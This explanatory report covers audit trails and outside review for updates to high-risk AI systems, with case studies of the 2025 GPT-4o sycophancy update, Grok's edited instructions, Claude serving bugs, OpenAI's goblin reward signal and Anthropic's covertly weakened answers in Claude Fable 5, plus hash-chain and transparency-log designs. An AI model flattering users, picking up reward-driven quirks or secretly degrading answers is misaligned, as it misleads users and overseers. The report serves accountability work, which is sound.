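# Audit trails and external review for updates to high-risk AI systems

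## What changes in a deployed AI system and what a record of it must show

An audit trail for an AI system is a chronological record that links each change in the system to the evidence and reason for it and the person who approved it. It is kept in a way that makes any later alteration of the record detectable. External review is the examination of that record, or of the system itself, by people who do not work for or answer to the company behind the system. Both matter because AI systems used in hiring, credit, medicine and driving keep changing after release, while much of the testing happens before release.

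An update is any change to a deployed system that can alter its behaviour, from a new model to a reworded instruction. The provider is the organisation that develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it in its own work.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains why tests before release cannot settle how a system will behave. Testing mostly takes place in controlled settings that miss much of real use, and the same input can produce different outputs on different runs. Updates add to the problem because the old test results then describe a version that is no longer in use.

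### What "high-risk" means

In the ordinary sense, a high-risk AI system is one whose errors can seriously harm someone's health, safety or rights. Risk is a matter of degree, so people can disagree about which systems qualify, but a law needs a boundary. For many systems, the EU's AI Act sets it by listing purposes, including recruitment, as *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) explains. The same language model can therefore count as high-risk when it ranks job applicants but not when it drafts a newsletter. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) describes an amendment under which the Act's main duties for listed uses such as hiring apply only from 2 December 2027.

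### What can change after release

A new version of a model usually means new weights, the numbers the model learns in training. Further training changes the weights, as do distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, and quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision to make the model cheaper to run.

A provider can also leave the weights alone and change something around them:

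- system instructions, the text that the operator places ahead of every request
- retrieval data, the documents that the system looks up before it answers
- tools, meaning other software that the model can call, such as a calendar or a database
- decoding settings, which control how long and how varied the output is
- safety filters, often separate models that block some inputs or outputs
- routing, the rule that decides which of several models handles a request
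- serving software, the programs that run the model and pass text in and out of it

In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) assign the weights to a "model layer" and most of the other items to a "system layer". They add a "surface layer" for differences between, say, a company's chatbot and the same model accessed through a programming interface (API). They criticize current rules for focusing on the model layer, since many of the changes that users notice happen elsewhere.

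In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, a programming assistant from the AI company Anthropic, complained that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes, none of them to the model's weights. On 4 March, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium to cut waiting times. On 26 March, it shipped a change that was meant to clear old reasoning once from any session idle for more than an hour, but a bug cleared it again on every later turn, which made the assistant forgetful. On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep answers short. Several weeks of internal testing had found no problem with that instruction, but engineers later ran a broader set of tests, and one showed a 3% drop.

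Each change reached different users on a different schedule, so their combined effect looked like a vague general decline, and Anthropic could not reproduce the problem at first. Finding the cause of the bug took more than a week, even though the company had its own change history, source code and engineers. An outsider with only the outputs would have had far less evidence.

The wording of an entry also matters. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) contains a worked example that splits a vague change-log entry for a medical AI system into two precise ones. One describes extra training of a small part of the model, and the other describes new guidelines in the document collection the model consults. With separate entries, a reviewer can ask for tests of each change and plan to reverse one without the other. A precise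 entry still doesn't prove the engineers did what it describes.

### Changes from suppliers, and drift

Many providers do not own the model their product is built on. A hiring tool may involve a supplier that trains and hosts a language model, a software company that builds the tool around it, and an employer that uses the tool. The software company can easily record the edits its own staff make, but the supplier also makes changes, which sometimes reach the tool automatically.

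Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models for business customers, offers three upgrade settings for its standard deployments. A customer can move to a new version when it becomes the default, move when the current version retires, or turn off automatic upgrades. With automatic upgrades off, the deployment stops working when the old version retires unless the customer has upgraded it by hand. Customers get at least two weeks' notice of a new default. A software company can therefore postpone its supplier's update but not refuse it indefinitely, and a company on the fastest setting may have only two weeks to repeat its fairness tests.

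Some suppliers change a model without changing its name. Abraham and Bucknall found that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases over nineteen months, so a log entry that records only that name does not identify the model. Punzi and colleagues point out that a company that builds a high-risk tool on someone else's model remains responsible for the tool's compliance, while the Act requires the supplier to give that company only high-level information. In their checklist for such companies, they ask whether errors in a third-party system, such as model updates that lead to unfair scores, could disrupt the company's own system.

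Drift occurs when the data or the users change and an unchanged system performs worse as a result. For example, a hiring tool tested on applicants with steady careers might perform worse after a wave of layoffs brings in thousands of people with gaps in their CVs. The change log would not record this, because nobody changed the system. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) describes the usual way to detect drift: monitoring software compares incoming data with reference data, often the training data, and raises an alarm when the difference passes a threshold. Retraining is a common response, so drift is also a frequent cause of updates.

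Ferrario and Hatherley mainly discuss the opposite situation, in which the same input produces a different output. They call it "update opacity" when users cannot tell why. The contrast suggests a rough test, in which an investigator puts an old application through the tool again. If nobody has changed the tool, the score should be about the same, however much the pool of applicants has shifted. If the score is very different, someone probably changed something. One rerun proves little, though, because outputs can vary considerably between runs.

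### Logs and audit trails

"Log" can mean a record of what the system did (its inputs and outputs, with timestamps) or a record of the changes people made to it. Engineers often store the two separately, and an investigator can learn almost nothing about one from a complete set of the other.

NIST's glossary of security terms defines an *audit log* as "a chronological record of system activities". It defines an *audit trail* as a record from which someone can reconstruct the events around an operation from start to finish. Neither definition mentions reasons or approvals, which an audit trail for a high-risk AI system also has to include.

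Drug manufacturing has a stricter tradition. PIC/S's *Annex 11*, a 2025 draft from an international scheme for medicines inspectors, covers computer systems in drug factories. Under the draft, the audit trail must record the user, the old and new values, the time, and the reason for the change, which the software requests when the user makes it. No user may edit the trail, and switching it off must create an entry.

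*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a trail that puts human decisions in the same record as technical events. It includes entries for approvals, waivers (permission to depart from a normal control, within stated limits) and formal statements (for example, that testing is complete). A hash chain, which ties each entry to the one before it, exposes later tampering. The paper states that such a trail establishes the order of events but not that one event caused another.

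Calls for this kind of record predate the current systems. In *AI System Documentation* (2024), NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, reviewed public comments. The document includes a proposal that deployers record what they deployed and what had changed before deployment, and another for an audit after every major update. One law firm suggested keeping the records for three years after a system goes out of use, and a group of music organisations wanted at least seven.

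### A rejection in March

Suppose an employer uses a hiring tool that scores applicants out of 100 and rejects anyone below 60. On 11 February an engineer at the company that makes the tool adds an instruction for the model to give less weight to experience more than ten years old. On 9 March a woman returning to work after raising children scores 57, and the employer rejects her. She complains, and an investigator asks for the records.

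| What the investigator wants to know | Where to find it |
|---|---|
| What score did she get, when, and from which version of the tool? | Log of what the system did |
| What was the wording before and after 11 February, and whose account made the edit? | Log of changes to the system |
| Why did the engineer make the edit, what tests came first, and who approved it? | Audit trail |
| Would she have passed under the January instructions? | None of these alone; someone has to rerun her application |

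An investigator who has only the log of the system's actions can see a score and a version number, but has no particular reason to look at February. The change log shows the new sentence. The audit trail might show that a manager approved it after customers complained about out-of-date skills, and that the approval was based on a test of 300 past applications in which nobody had looked separately at people with career breaks. Neither log could support that finding about the company's judgement.

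The rerun is difficult because it needs the exact wording of the old instructions, the old settings, the same underlying model and several runs of each version. If the supplier had also moved the tool to a new model on 1 March, either change could explain a different score. If the old model has since been retired, the investigator may never be able to separate their effects. A provider's trail therefore has to include its supplier's changes as well as its own, and somebody has to keep the old versions working.

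### Three meanings of "tier"

Discussions of AI oversight use "tier" or "level" for three different things, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

Tiers classify AI systems by their purpose. The AI Act, for example, bans some practices, places heavy obligations on high-risk systems, and requires only transparency from another group.

Abraham and Bucknall propose sorting updates into three tiers. A large shift in what a system can do, or in what it refuses to do, should require a full re-evaluation. A smaller but measurable shift in behaviour should require new documentation, and any change to a component such as the instructions or a filter should require disclosure within a fixed period. Their thresholds are illustrative, and they leave open how to set them.

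*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 proposal for outside audits of the leading AI developers, sets out four "AI Assurance Levels". A higher level means that readers can put more trust in the audit's findings, not that the system is more dangerous.

These vary independently. The hiring tool in the example belongs to the Act's high-risk tier, yet the edit to it was a single sentence, and an auditor who read only the company's own paperwork could offer little assurance about the effect. A short edit can still matter, as Anthropic's two-sentence instruction about brevity shows. Sorting changes by the component they touch is quick and leaves little room for dispute, but it reveals little about harm. Sorting them by effect is better in principle but depends on having the right tests, which Anthropic did not run on its instruction until afterwards.

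### Five questions for comparing rules

Medical devices, cars, bank models and hiring tools come under different rules, with different vocabularies for similar duties. Five questions make them comparable.

1. What does the organisation record? It may keep only outputs, or also changes, reasons and approvals. It may or may not include changes that came from a supplier.

2. Who decides how serious a change is? If the provider decides, it has an interest in the answer "minor", because a serious change usually brings cost and delay.

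3. What can an outsider see? Abraham and Bucknall checked nine companies that offer their own models through an API. None published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model on offer was the one in the safety documents. They relied on public documents and ordinary access, so the companies may keep better records internally. "Independent" does not always mean external, either. In the draft from PIC/S, an independent reviewer is a colleague who was not directly involved in the work.

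4. When does the review happen? It can come before an update goes live, on a fixed date, or after an incident. PIC/S wants staff to review the audit trail before a batch of medicine leaves the factory, unless they can justify waiting. It also wants periodic reviews of the whole system, which look for undocumented changes and for the combined effect of several small ones. A review that starts only when someone reports a change would miss the undocumented ones entirely.

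5. What follows from a bad finding? The provider may have to undo the update, repeat an assessment or withdraw the product, or the finding may simply go into a file. In the hiring example there is also the matter of whether anyone must reopen the woman's application, and those of everyone else the tool rejected after 11 February.

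## Three updates that went wrong: GPT-4o, Grok and Claude in 2025

In 2025 OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic each had to explain publicly why an update had made a chatbot behave badly. OpenAI had approved a change it should have held back. At xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, someone edited the chatbot's instructions without permission. Anthropic made routine changes to the software that runs its models and took weeks to connect them with users' complaints.

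All three products were general chatbots, not systems in the EU's high-risk category. They are still good test cases for an audit trail because the companies published dates and causes. However, the public has no internal records to check the companies' accounts against.

### GPT-4o: a bad decision through the proper channels

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

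The cause lay in training, where OpenAI gives the model a prompt, scores its responses with a set of reward signals, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The signals cover correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, among other things. For this update, engineers combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' ratings can favour agreeable answers, which probably made the shift towards sycophancy larger.

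The combined model's results on prepared sets of questions generally looked good. OpenAI also gave the new version to a small group of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users. No release test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published principles for its models discourage it and staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for a while.

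Some of the expert testers, who try each new model by hand, reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Some were concerned about its tone and style, but nobody flagged sycophancy by name. OpenAI chose to rely on the good numbers over these impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

By Sunday 27 April, staff could see something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system instructions, which quickly reduced the flattery, and on Monday they began returning all users to the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours, and the episode lasted around five days.

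A precise audit trail entry about the new reward signal would have made little difference during those five days. OpenAI knew what it had changed and still had the old version, so it could roll back the whole update without working out which change had caused the problem.

The testers' doubts are more promising to record. If OpenAI's process had required the approver to answer each open objection in writing, someone might have asked what "off" meant and found that no test covered it. But the decision-makers had already weighed the doubts, so a written record might not have changed their minds. Such records would probably be more useful across many updates. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. With every objection on file, a reviewer could count how often testers had felt the same unease about a version that turned out fine. It is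 hard to know how much weight their unease deserved in April without that count.

OpenAI did not publicly disclose the testers' concerns until its second post, on 2 May. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and did not mention that anyone had raised a concern before the release. The two explanations can both be true, but the first gives a company a reason only to change its training, while the second also gives it a reason to change who can stop a launch.

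OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests, let behaviour problems block a launch even when the metrics looked good, and sometimes invite volunteers to try a model early. It also promised to announce even subtle updates. It had said little about the GPT-4o update because it didn't expect users to notice much. Anyone can check whether OpenAI publishes announcements, but checking whether a tester's doubts ever block a launch requires access to the approval records, including those for updates that OpenAI never released.

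### Grok: an edit without permission, then old instructions by accident

xAI's chatbot, Grok, replies to users on the social network X. In May 2025 it began inserting remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim with little evidence, into conversations about unrelated subjects. According to the company's explanation, reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, someone bypassed xAI's review process at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May and made an unauthorised change to Grok's system instructions so that it would give a particular response on a political topic.

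xAI said it would publish Grok's instructions on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could review every change. It promised further checks to stop employees editing the instructions without review, and a team on duty around the clock to deal with bad answers that automated systems missed. It did not name the person responsible, give the wording of the edit, or explain how the person had bypassed the review.

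In a similar case in February, Grok briefly censored some sources and xAI also blamed an unauthorised change, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. Two such edits in about three months suggest the review was easy to avoid.

xAI could give the time of the May edit fairly exactly, so it evidently had some kind of log. Extra fields for reasons and test results would have achieved nothing, because a person who skips the review will not fill in the form. A list of approved instructions could have helped if the release software had checked against it. The software could have refused to load any wording that was not on the list, or at least raised an alarm at 3:15 a.m. The lock or alarm would have shortened the harm, but it needs a reliable record of approvals to work from.

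An outside reviewer would also need this record to test xAI's claim that the edit was "unauthorised", meaning that nobody with the power to approve it had done so. The reviewer would have to see the approvals and the permissions of the account that made the edit, with some assurance that nobody had altered either afterwards. The public had none of these and had to take xAI's word. Grok told users that a "rogue employee" was to blame, but a chatbot's reply is not evidence of what happened inside the company.

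At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated code that Grok depended on, which brought abandoned instructions back into use. Grok began posting antisemitic remarks, in what became known as the "MechaHitler" episode. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot on X, according to a Grok team thread quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). The team also wrote that it had noticed the bad responses on the morning of 8 July. If both statements are right, the update stayed live until about 3 p.m. that day, at least three hours after staff noticed.

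To find the cause, the team removed parts of the instructions and watched how Grok's behaviour changed. They traced the problem to three passages, and their findings are preserved on the blog of the software developer Simon Willison (2025). One passage told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, another to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and keep things engaging. Together they led Grok to echo hateful posts in the same thread. The last two would look like ordinary style advice to most reviewers, so a human check of the wording might well have let them through.

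xAI did not describe this update as unauthorised. It was a change to code that turned out to be a change to Grok's instructions as well, and a change log might have recorded only the code. A more useful entry would have been the complete text that the model received, saved automatically whenever that text changed. Anyone comparing the entries for 7 and 8 July could then have seen the old lines reappear. The team would still have needed its experiments to learn which of them did the damage, but it could have restored the previous text first.

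Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, pointed out that the line about political correctness never appeared in the public record of instructions that xAI had promised in May. Someone who read every published change would therefore have missed the one that mattered. xAI was updating the public copy by hand, and Willison suggested publishing new instructions automatically whenever they went live. After the July failure, xAI removed the old code and said it was publishing the new instructions.

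### Claude: changes to the servers

In early August 2025, some users began to complain that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published on 17 September, traced the problem to three bugs in the software and settings used to run the models. As Anthropic described them, none of the bugs involved a change to the models' weights.

| What went wrong | Start | Models | Remedy |
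|---|---|---|---|
| Some ordinary requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | Fix deployed on 4 September, though not yet on every platform |
| A wrong setting occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Reversed on 2 September |
| New code for choosing the next word exposed a hidden bug | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | Reversed from 4 September, one model at a time |

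The routing bug at first affected about 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how the system spreads requests across servers, which accidentally sent more of them to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the share reached 16%. Some users had a larger share of their requests misrouted, because anyone sent to the wrong server once was likely to be sent there again. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. Among customers who reached Claude through Google's cloud service, fewer than 0.0004% of requests were misrouted.

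The bug in choosing words had a longer history. A language model gives each possible next token (a word or part of one) a probability, and the software picks from a list of the more likely ones. In December 2024, Anthropic found that on one type of chip the most likely token sometimes disappeared from the list, and engineers added a workaround. In August 2025, they fixed what they believed was the root cause and removed the workaround. But the workaround had also been hiding another fault, in a fast method for finding the most likely tokens that sometimes returned completely wrong results. This fault appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated conditions, such as whether debugging tools were switched on.

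Anthropic took 30 days to deploy a fix for the routing bug. The early complaints looked like normal user feedback, and the company opened an investigation only in late August. Its tests did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy controls limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. The symptoms also differed between platforms, so the complaints did not seem to have a common cause. When complaints jumped on 29 August, the engineers did not immediately suspect the routing change they had made that day.

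The most useful record would have been a dated list of every change to servers, routing and settings, kept in the same place as the list of model releases, along with a note attached to each response identifying the server and software version that produced it. With both, an engineer could have grouped the complaints by server and seen where the bad answers were coming from, often without reading anyone's conversation.

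Requiring approval would have helped little, because each change had a sensible purpose and a manager would presumably have signed it. Recording the reason for the December workaround would not have helped either, since the engineers knew the reason and thought they had dealt with it. Automatic timestamps would have helped slightly, since Anthropic's own account gives both 25 August and 26 August as the date of the new word-choosing code.

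Anthropic's public incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), gave customers incomplete information. The entry for 9 September listed two bugs and described the share of Sonnet 4 requests affected as "a small percentage". Anthropic added Opus 3 on 12 September. It gave the figure of 16% only in the postmortem, more than a month after the routing bug began. A company using Claude to screen job applications would have needed to know much sooner, and to know which of its own requests had gone to the wrong server.

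### Cases from 2026

Anthropic promised more sensitive tests in September 2025 and said it would run them continuously on the systems its customers use. Its tests still missed the bug that made Claude Code forgetful the following spring, as did human and automated code reviews. Two unrelated experiments, one of them running only inside the company, also made the bug harder to reproduce. Anthropic has since said that more of its staff will use exactly the same version as the public, and that it has built tools to make changes to the system instructions easier to review and audit. An audit trail for such a product would have to record which version each group of users had, including staff, because an internal test might otherwise succeed on a version the public doesn't have.

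OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the company's models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins too often. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and the habit became more obvious in later models. OpenAI traced it to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". A reward signal meant to encourage that personality had been giving higher scores to answers that mentioned creatures.

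Mentions of goblins then spread to answers outside the Nerdy setting. OpenAI found that they rose during training both with and without that setting, and that some of the models' answers mentioning goblins had gone into the data for further training. It removed the reward signal and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding tool to limit the mentions.

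Nobody was harmed, but a hiring model could pick up a preference for a certain style of CV in the same way. Unlike in the 2025 incidents, there was no single bad release to reverse, and by the time the behaviour was obvious, its cause was several versions old. An audit trail that starts afresh with each model would miss that cause. A useful trail would record the reward signals used in earlier training and the origin of the training data, including which earlier model had written it.

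Another case from 2026 involved a change that was approved and documented but deliberately hidden from users. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June with limits on its help with advanced AI development. When the system detected such a request, it would weaken the answer without telling the user. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the company disclosed the limits in one paragraph of a 319-page safety document and expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic. After strong criticism from researchers, Anthropic reversed the policy within about a day of launch.

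In a statement quoted by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Anthropic explained why it had hidden the safeguard. It said that a visible safeguard takes longer to build because people can probe it for weaknesses, while a hidden one can be narrower and catch fewer innocent requests. The company called its choice the wrong tradeoff. Under the new policy, a flagged request would go visibly to an older model, and software developers would receive a reason for the refusal.

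Even a perfect internal audit trail would have changed nothing in this case, since Anthropic knew what it was doing and why. But the customer's own log would have recorded what looked like a normal answer from Fable 5, with no sign that anything had weakened it.

The episode also made later denials harder to believe. In November 2026, some users accused Claude of sabotaging their machine-learning work. According to *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’* (Pearl, 2026), an Anthropic spokesperson replied that "we don't degrade answers about AI research at serving time", but said that the company had limited some of those skills in Fable 5.2 during training. One accuser had noted that Claude would admit to "a mistake" when challenged. *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* (Breunig, 2026) argues that a model's apology is not evidence of anything, and traces much of the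 distrust to the hidden limits in June. Users cannot easily tell whether a poor answer comes from a limit imposed in training, a hidden filter or an ordinary error. An outside reviewer with access to Anthropic's serving records could probably determine whether there was a filter.

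## A design for an audit trail that outsiders can check

Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI each eventually worked out what had gone wrong, but outsiders had to trust their accounts. An investigator needs to reconstruct events quickly, and anyone who distrusts the company also needs to know that the record is the original. The design that Ojewale and colleagues published in January 2026 mostly helps with reconstruction. The better ideas for catching a dishonest company come from transparency logs, public records that engineers built to expose false website certificates and tampered software downloads.

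### Capture, store and use

Ojewale and colleagues divide the work into three layers. One captures events through small pieces of code that a company attaches to tools it already has. The training software reports each round of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model, often on the company's own data) and each evaluation, with the scores and the versions of the code and data. The deployment software reports when a version goes live, when the group of users who receive it changes, and when anyone alters the serving settings, such as the instructions. Monitoring tools report drift alarms and incidents.

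Decision-makers use a short form to add approvals, waivers and formal statements, which the paper calls attestations, to the same record. They give a reason, name the model or deployment the decision covers, add any conditions and link the supporting documents.

The store layer adds each event to the end of a file or database that nobody is supposed to edit. The use layer is the software that lets an auditor read this record, check it for tampering, pull out everything about one deployment, compare two releases or export a selection. The system can log each export as another event, which shows who looked at what.

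Every event has the same core fields:

- an event identifier, a timestamp and the type of event
- the system and the actor
- identifiers for the model, the dataset and the deployment
- free-form details
- the hash of the previous event, the event's own hash and, optionally, a signature

The core has no separate identifier for a set of instructions, although changed instructions caused both of Grok's failures in 2025. Engineers would have to record instructions in the free-form details, where one might paste the full text and another might write "prompt tweaked". The paper's design lets each sector add a "profile" with further required fields and rules. A profile for high-risk systems could require an approval before every deployment, and an auditor could then search for deployments without one.

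### From a complaint to a timeline

In one of the paper's scenarios, a bank deploys an assistant called BankGPT to answer customers' questions about mortgages. The bank takes a base model from a supplier and fine-tunes it on old customer-service transcripts and its own mortgage policies. It then connects the model to its product catalogue and releases it to some web and mobile users. Loan officers still make the lending decisions. Months later, a customer complains that the assistant recommended a mortgage the bank's underwriters then found unsuitable for the customer's income and risk profile.

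With a trail in place, the bank's investigators could start from the date of the conversation and work backwards:

1. The deployment and rollout events show which version the customer's group was using that day.
2. The latest settings event before the conversation gives the instructions, the decoding settings and the connection to the catalogue.
3. The model's identifier leads back to its fine-tuning data and to the test results at sign-off.
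4. Approvals and waivers with the same identifiers show who allowed the release, for which users and on what conditions.

Suppose the bank originally approved the assistant to explain products, and someone changed its instructions in May so that it could also recommend them. If the approval for that change cites only the original tests, the investigators have found that nobody tested the recommendations. They can raise this with the person who approved the change.

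They would still have to read the conversation and interview staff to learn why this customer got this advice, as Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge. With the trail, they would not have to piece together versions and approvals from configuration files and old emails. The trail is less complete for the base model, because the bank can record only what its supplier discloses.

The scenario is a sketch and has not been tested at a real bank. The paper presents a small open-source library that records training runs, requests and approvals, which shows that the software is easy to add. It does not test whether a trail changes how engineers and managers behave, and leaves that to future field experiments.

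### Three linked entries

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data. The same data always produce the same hash, and even a tiny change produces a completely different one. The library uses a standard method called SHA-256, whose hashes are 32 bytes long. Each entry's hash covers both its own contents and the hash of the entry before it:

hash of entry *n* = SHA-256(contents of entry *n* + hash of entry *n* − 1)

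The first entry has no predecessor, so it uses the fixed word "GENESIS". The table applies this to the hiring tool from the first section, whose maker told the model on 11 February to give less weight to old experience. The entries and hashes are invented, and the hashes are shortened to four characters.

| Entry | Contents | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 February: test on 300 past applications | GENESIS | 7c1e |
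| 2 | 11 February, 09:10: product manager approves, on condition that someone checks applicants with career breaks within 14 days | 7c1e | b904 |
| 3 | 11 February, 10:00: instructions v15 replace v14 | b904 | 2fd8 |

Nobody does the check, and after the rejected applicant complains in March, someone at the company deletes the condition from entry 2. An auditor who recalculates the hash of the edited entry gets 51aa, which doesn't match the stored hash, b904, and so can tell that the entry was changed. If that person also changes the stored hash to 51aa, the auditor can still detect the edit because entry 3 lists b904 as the previous hash.

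But the culprit can also change the previous hash in entry 3 to 51aa and recalculate that entry, which gives a new final hash, say 93c7. All three entries are now consistent, so the auditor's software reports no problem. In a real log, the culprit would have to recalculate every later entry too, which takes a computer seconds.

Cutting off the end is even easier. If the company deletes entry 3, the first two still form a valid chain. Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying the chain confirms that nobody has altered or truncated the record, but that is true only if the auditor knows from another source what the last hash should be.

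The remedy is to give the latest hash to someone outside the company. If the company had sent 2fd8 to a regulator on the evening of 11 February, neither the rewritten chain nor the shortened one would match it. The regulator could learn nothing about the contents from the hash, which is only 32 bytes long.

In *AuditWeave*, Nakrani (2026) timed hash chaining in a small Python library of the same name. Recording an event took 22.42 microseconds, compared with 0.24 microseconds for adding it to an ordinary list. That is 93 times as long, but negligible compared with the tens or hundreds of milliseconds a model takes to respond. Checking a chain of 100,000 events took 1.21 seconds.

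Nakrani also tampered with chains 2,000 times, split equally among edits, deletions, insertions and changes of order, and the software detected every case. This mainly confirms that the code works, because the mathematics guarantees the result for that kind of tampering. The 500 deletions presumably never removed just the last entry, since neither of the checks Nakrani describes would detect that. Nakrani acknowledges that an owner could recalculate the whole chain, and leaves storing hashes externally to future versions.

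### Checking one entry without seeing the rest

A simple chain is awkward for outsiders to check. To check the third of a million entries against the lodged hash, an auditor also needs all the later entries, many of which may concern other customers.

Transparency logs arrange the hashes in a Merkle tree instead. In a log with eight entries, the software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs (1 with 2, 3 with 4, and so on). It hashes those four results in pairs to get two, then hashes the two together to get one, called the root. Changing any entry changes the root.

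An inclusion proof shows that an entry belongs to the tree. For entry 3, the company gives the auditor the entry and three hashes: the hash of entry 4, the combined hash of entries 1 and 2, and the combined hash of entries 5 to 8. The auditor hashes entry 3, combines the result with each of these in turn, and should get the root that the company lodged earlier. The auditor can do this without seeing the other seven entries.

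Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to the proof. A proof for a log of a million entries therefore needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, according to *Inclusion proofs and consistency proofs* in The Quipu-Log Book, the manual of a logging program. Someone investigating the March rejection could receive the three February entries, with a short proof for each, and nothing about the tool's other updates.

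A consistency proof shows that entries have been added to a log but none have been changed or removed. Suppose an auditor saved the root when the log had four entries, and it now has six. The company supplies the combined hash of entries 5 and 6, and the auditor combines it with the saved root. If the result matches the current root, the first four entries are unchanged. The check works the same way for other sizes but needs a few more hashes. If the company has cut the log back to three entries, it cannot produce a valid proof.

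This works only if someone has saved the earlier roots. Transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* explains that without them, an owner could recalculate the whole tree around a false entry and nobody could tell. If the company lodges a root only once a week, it can add an entry on Tuesday and remove it on Thursday without trace, so it should send a root outside the company soon after every update.

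### Signatures and witnesses

A digital signature shows which private key signed a piece of data, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. Signatures help when several organisations write to one log, since each can sign its own entries, but they do not stop a company from signing a rewritten log. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) notes that Amazon's cloud logs are tamper-evident only for customers who trust Amazon to run them. That trust fails when the operator is a party to the dispute, and a provider that keeps its own update log is a party whenever someone complains.

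A dishonest operator can also keep two logs, showing one to the regulator and the other to customers, and both would pass every test described so far. Transparency logs address this with witnesses, which are independent services that sign a log's root only after checking that it is consistent with the last root they signed. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains that one honest witness is enough to show that entries have only been added to a log, but several are needed to show that everyone sees the same log.

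Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* describes a working example, a public directory of encryption keys. Its users accept a root only if two of three chosen witnesses have signed it. Two different versions of the log would need four signatures from three witnesses, so at least one witness would have to sign both. Under a looser rule, such as any three of ten witnesses, two separate groups could sign different versions. To address this, Valsorda proposes that the people who check the log be shown signatures from at least eight of the ten witnesses.

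Witnesses take few resources to run because they store only the latest root of each log, and they add less than a second to each update of Valsorda's directory. Making them independent is harder. Transparency.dev reports that trusted custodians hold 15 dedicated witness devices, but one team at Google is responsible for all of them.

Witnesses do not check whether entries are true. Valsorda writes that a transparency log is useless unless someone monitors it. In the key directory, users are the natural monitors because each can recognise a false key under their own email address. A rejected job applicant cannot recognise a false entry in the same way, because she does not know what the tool's instructions were on 9 March. The supplier could recognise a false entry about its own model, and an employer could notice a logged update it was never told about. To check other entries, an outside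 reviewer would have to compare them with other evidence.

### A minimum record for one update

Ojewale and colleagues spread the facts about an update over several events. For the hiring tool's February update, they should add up to at least this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Identifiers before and after | Instructions v14 and v15, with a hash of each full text; the supplier's model, by exact version, unchanged |
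| Reason | Customers complained that the tool overrated out-of-date skills |
| Evaluation | 300 past applications; no separate results for people with career breaks |
| Author and approver | An engineer and the product manager, both by name; the manager's 14-day condition |
| Scope | All customers, from 10:00 on 11 February |
| Rollback path | Restore v14; any engineer on duty may do it; the supplier will keep the current model until 30 June |

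The identifiers should cover everything that shapes the output, including parts that nobody meant to change, such as the old instructions that returned to Grok in July 2025.

The evaluation field should list the known gaps in testing as well as the results. A reviewer who sees only "300 past applications, passed" has little reason to ask whether the test covered applicants with career breaks.

The record should give the date when the supplier will retire the old model. After that date, no one can roll back to it or rerun a disputed application on it.

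Some updates won't fit the usual order. An engineer who is stopping harm overnight cannot wait for a manager to approve the update, so the record would contain a waiver and a deadline for that approval. When a supplier changes its model, the hiring company has no author of its own to name, but it can record the supplier's notice, the tests it ran afterwards and the person who decided to keep using the model.

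### When an AI agent writes the change

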